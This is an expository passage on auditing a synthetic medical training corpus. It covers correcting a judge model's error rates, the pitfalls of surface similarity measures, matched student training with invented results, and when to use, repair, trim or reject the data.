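The bought answers contain about 200,000 claims, and the pharmacy uses a model judge to check them all. Let s be the share of false claims that the judge flags, a the share of true claims that it flags by mistake, and f the share of claims that are really false. The share it flags overall is

flagged = s × f + a × (1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = (flagged − a) / (s − a)

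*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of false claims and passes 95% of true ones, so s is 0.80 and a is 0.05. It flags 8% of the claims in the bought answers. Then f = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which is half the share the judge flagged. The table shows what happens if the pharmacy deletes everything the judge flags.

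| | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 192,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| Deleted | 9,600 | 6,400 | 40% |
| Left | 182,400 | 1,600 | 0.9% |

Deletion reduces the error rate from 4% to about 0.9%, but it also removes 5% of the true claims. Of the deleted claims, 60% are true. If most of these true claims concern rare medicines, the filter will leave a gap in the corpus's coverage.

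The pharmacy has to measure s and a itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so on examples that people have labelled. But if a pharmacist labels 500 random claims from the bought answers, only about 20 will be false. If the judge catches 16 of these, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Across that interval, the estimated error rate of the bought answers runs from 3.4% to 5.9%. The share of claims still false after filtering is much less certain, running from 0.2% to 2.8%. To narrow these ranges, the pharmacist needs to label many more false claims.

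The estimate is also sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the judge really flags 7% of true claims instead of 5%, the same 8% implies that only 1.4% of the claims are false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is even less stable with a weak judge. In that case s and a are close together, so the formula divides by a number near zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct the result for 65,704 pairs. To allow for clustering, they recalculated it 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of single pairs. They note that the method assumes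 the judge is equally accurate on all pairs.

The pharmacy makes the same assumption if it applies one pair of error rates to the whole corpus. A judge that is accurate on common painkillers may be much less accurate on drugs for rare diseases, so the pharmacist should label enough claims about each to compare the judge's error rates.

### Measures that look only at the surface

The pharmacy could, for example, compare the vocabulary of the corpus with that of real patients' questions, which is much cheaper than paying a pharmacist. But such comparisons can be misleading, as *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) found with generated conversations in which a model uses software tools.

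The team gave a generator between zero and five real conversations as examples. With more examples, vocabulary overlap with the real data rose steadily from 0.39 to 0.68, but other measures of quality didn't improve consistently. On conversations about tourist attractions, the team compared how often three models succeeded on the real and the generated tasks. The average gap in success rates was 0.03 with no examples and 0.12 to 0.14 with five, so by this measure the generated tasks became less like the real ones.

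In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues filled an entire dataset with copies of one conversation. Of the final outputs, 99% resembled something in the real data, yet they covered only 0.4% of the real outputs. The study concerns data for testing models and doesn't show how much a student model would learn from such data. But a training corpus could also cover too little of the real data, and a high similarity score wouldn't reveal it.

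Perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict, has similar problems. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" unusually had the highest. *REER-PT* (2026) lowered the perplexity of training documents by adding generated notes to them, but acknowledges that part of the drop may have occurred because the notes were more fluent and predictable than the documents. For the pharmacy, an answer with a familiar but outdated dose could have a lower perplexity than one with the new dose.

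Surface measures can still be useful for comparing large collections of real text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three web corpora. The closer a corpus's word frequencies were to those of a science test, the better the model scored on it (73.7, 70.2 and 60.8). But none of these corpora was designed to match the test. A generator can copy the vocabulary of patients' questions without giving correct answers, so the pharmacy can treat a poor match as a warning but shouldn't approve text just because it matches well.

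### Training matched students

To find out what the student will learn from the corpus, which neither an audit nor a surface measure shows, the pharmacy trains some copies of the student on text that includes the corpus and others on the same text with ordinary medical text in place of the corpus. All the copies start from the same model and use the same settings. They also train on the same amount of text, because otherwise a student might do better with the corpus only because it had trained for longer. The pharmacy repeats each training run three times and averages the scores, because random variation between runs can look like an effect of the data.

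The test questions come from real patients, and pharmacists write the reference answers. The pharmacy removes any question that also appears in the corpus. Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies of clinical models trained on generated text test them only on more generated text. Such tests can miss mistakes that the student copied from the generator.

A corpus that gives the best average score can also do worse than others on some tasks. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared students trained on three generated corpora with a model that had no such training. The student trained on the paper's own corpus had the best overall score, 85.2%. But on tasks that required several different tools at once, it scored 80.0%, while a student trained on one of the other corpora scored 83.5%. The researchers also tested models on questions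 from each corpus, leaving out the student trained on that corpus because it would have had an advantage.

The pharmacy therefore uses three groups of questions: 1,000 about common medicines, 300 about rare ones, and 300 that lack information needed for a safe answer, such as a child's weight. The right response to the last group is to ask for the missing information or refer the person to a pharmacist. Pharmacists mark the answers without knowing which student wrote them, and count dangerous answers separately from other wrong ones.

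The table shows the invented results in percent. "Filtered" means that the pharmacy has deleted the claims the judge flagged.

| | No corpus | Whole corpus | Leaflet-based answers only | Leaflet-based and filtered bought answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common medicines: correct | 61 | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| Rare medicines: correct | 40 | 43 | 49 | 48 |
| Rare medicines: dangerous | 5 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Missing information: asked or referred | 68 | 41 | 52 | 47 |

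The one-point differences are too small to mean anything. The rise in dangerous answers with the whole corpus, from 15 to 33 out of 300, is harder to dismiss. If the pharmacy had tested only questions about common medicines, it would have approved the whole corpus.

The trial can miss problems. A student that gives no dangerous answers to 300 questions could still give them up to 1% of the time, and a false claim about a single medicine may never come up. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations of generated data measure only how well a trained model performs, and they argue for examining the data directly as well. If the generator and the student are closely related, the pharmacy should also test for hidden traits that have nothing to do with medicine.

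### Use, repair, keep a part or reject

The pharmacy could use a corpus unchanged if the student improved on the real questions without getting worse on those about rare medicines or with missing information, and if the audit's upper bound was low enough. The upper bound matters more than the best estimate because a small sample can give a low estimate by chance. The whole corpus fails this test because it contains dangerous answers and the student got worse on questions with missing information.

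Keeping only part of a corpus makes sense when most of the faults are in a part that the developer can separate. Here, the pharmacy keeps only the leaflet-based answers because they provide nearly all the benefit on common medicines without the extra dangerous answers on rare ones.

The pharmacy rejects the bought answers. Even after filtering, they bring no clear gain, and the rate of dangerous answers is 8% instead of 5%. That difference could be chance, but the pharmacy has no reason to take the risk. The supplier can't provide sources, so nobody can use them to correct the remaining errors. If the filtered answers had greatly improved the results for rare medicines, it might have been worth paying pharmacists to check those answers one by one.

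Repair is worth trying when a fault has a known cause. The leaflet-based answers made the student less likely to ask for missing information, probably because every question in that part of the data has a complete answer. The pharmacy adds 10,000 questions that lack an essential detail, with responses that ask for it, and trains the student again. The student then responds correctly to 71% of the questions with missing information and still answers 73% of the questions about common medicines. The second figure matters because a student can learn to ask for more information even when the question is complete.

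Repairs can cause new faults, so repaired text needs the same checks as the original. Wang and colleagues tried to make a dataset more varied by replacing words such as "art" with "sporting" in requests for tourist attractions. Variety improved, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%, because a request for sporting attractions might still be followed by a question about museums. Deleting too much is also a risk. In a toy experiment by Myakala and colleagues, removing 75% of a contaminated corpus also removed some of the true facts the student was supposed to learn.

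The acceptable rate of false claims depends on what the claims are about and what the student's mistakes could cause. No experiment shows that a corpus with 0.9% false claims is safe to train on, or that one with 2% is not. The pharmacy might accept errors in 1% of claims about a tablet's colour, but in only 1 of 10,000 claims about doses. To show by sampling that the doses meet that limit, a pharmacist would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no errors. It is easier to have a program compare every dose with the leaflet and send the ones it can't match to the pharmacist.

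The trial can't set the limits either. Suppose the pharmacy couldn't separate the two parts of the corpus, and 500 of every 10,000 patient questions are about rare medicines and the rest about common ones. Training on the whole corpus would give about 1,330 more correct answers about common medicines and 30 more dangerous answers about rare ones. The corpus is a clear success by average accuracy, but whether the extra correct answers justify 30 dangerous ones depends on how serious the harm would be and whether a pharmacist reads each answer before the patient does.
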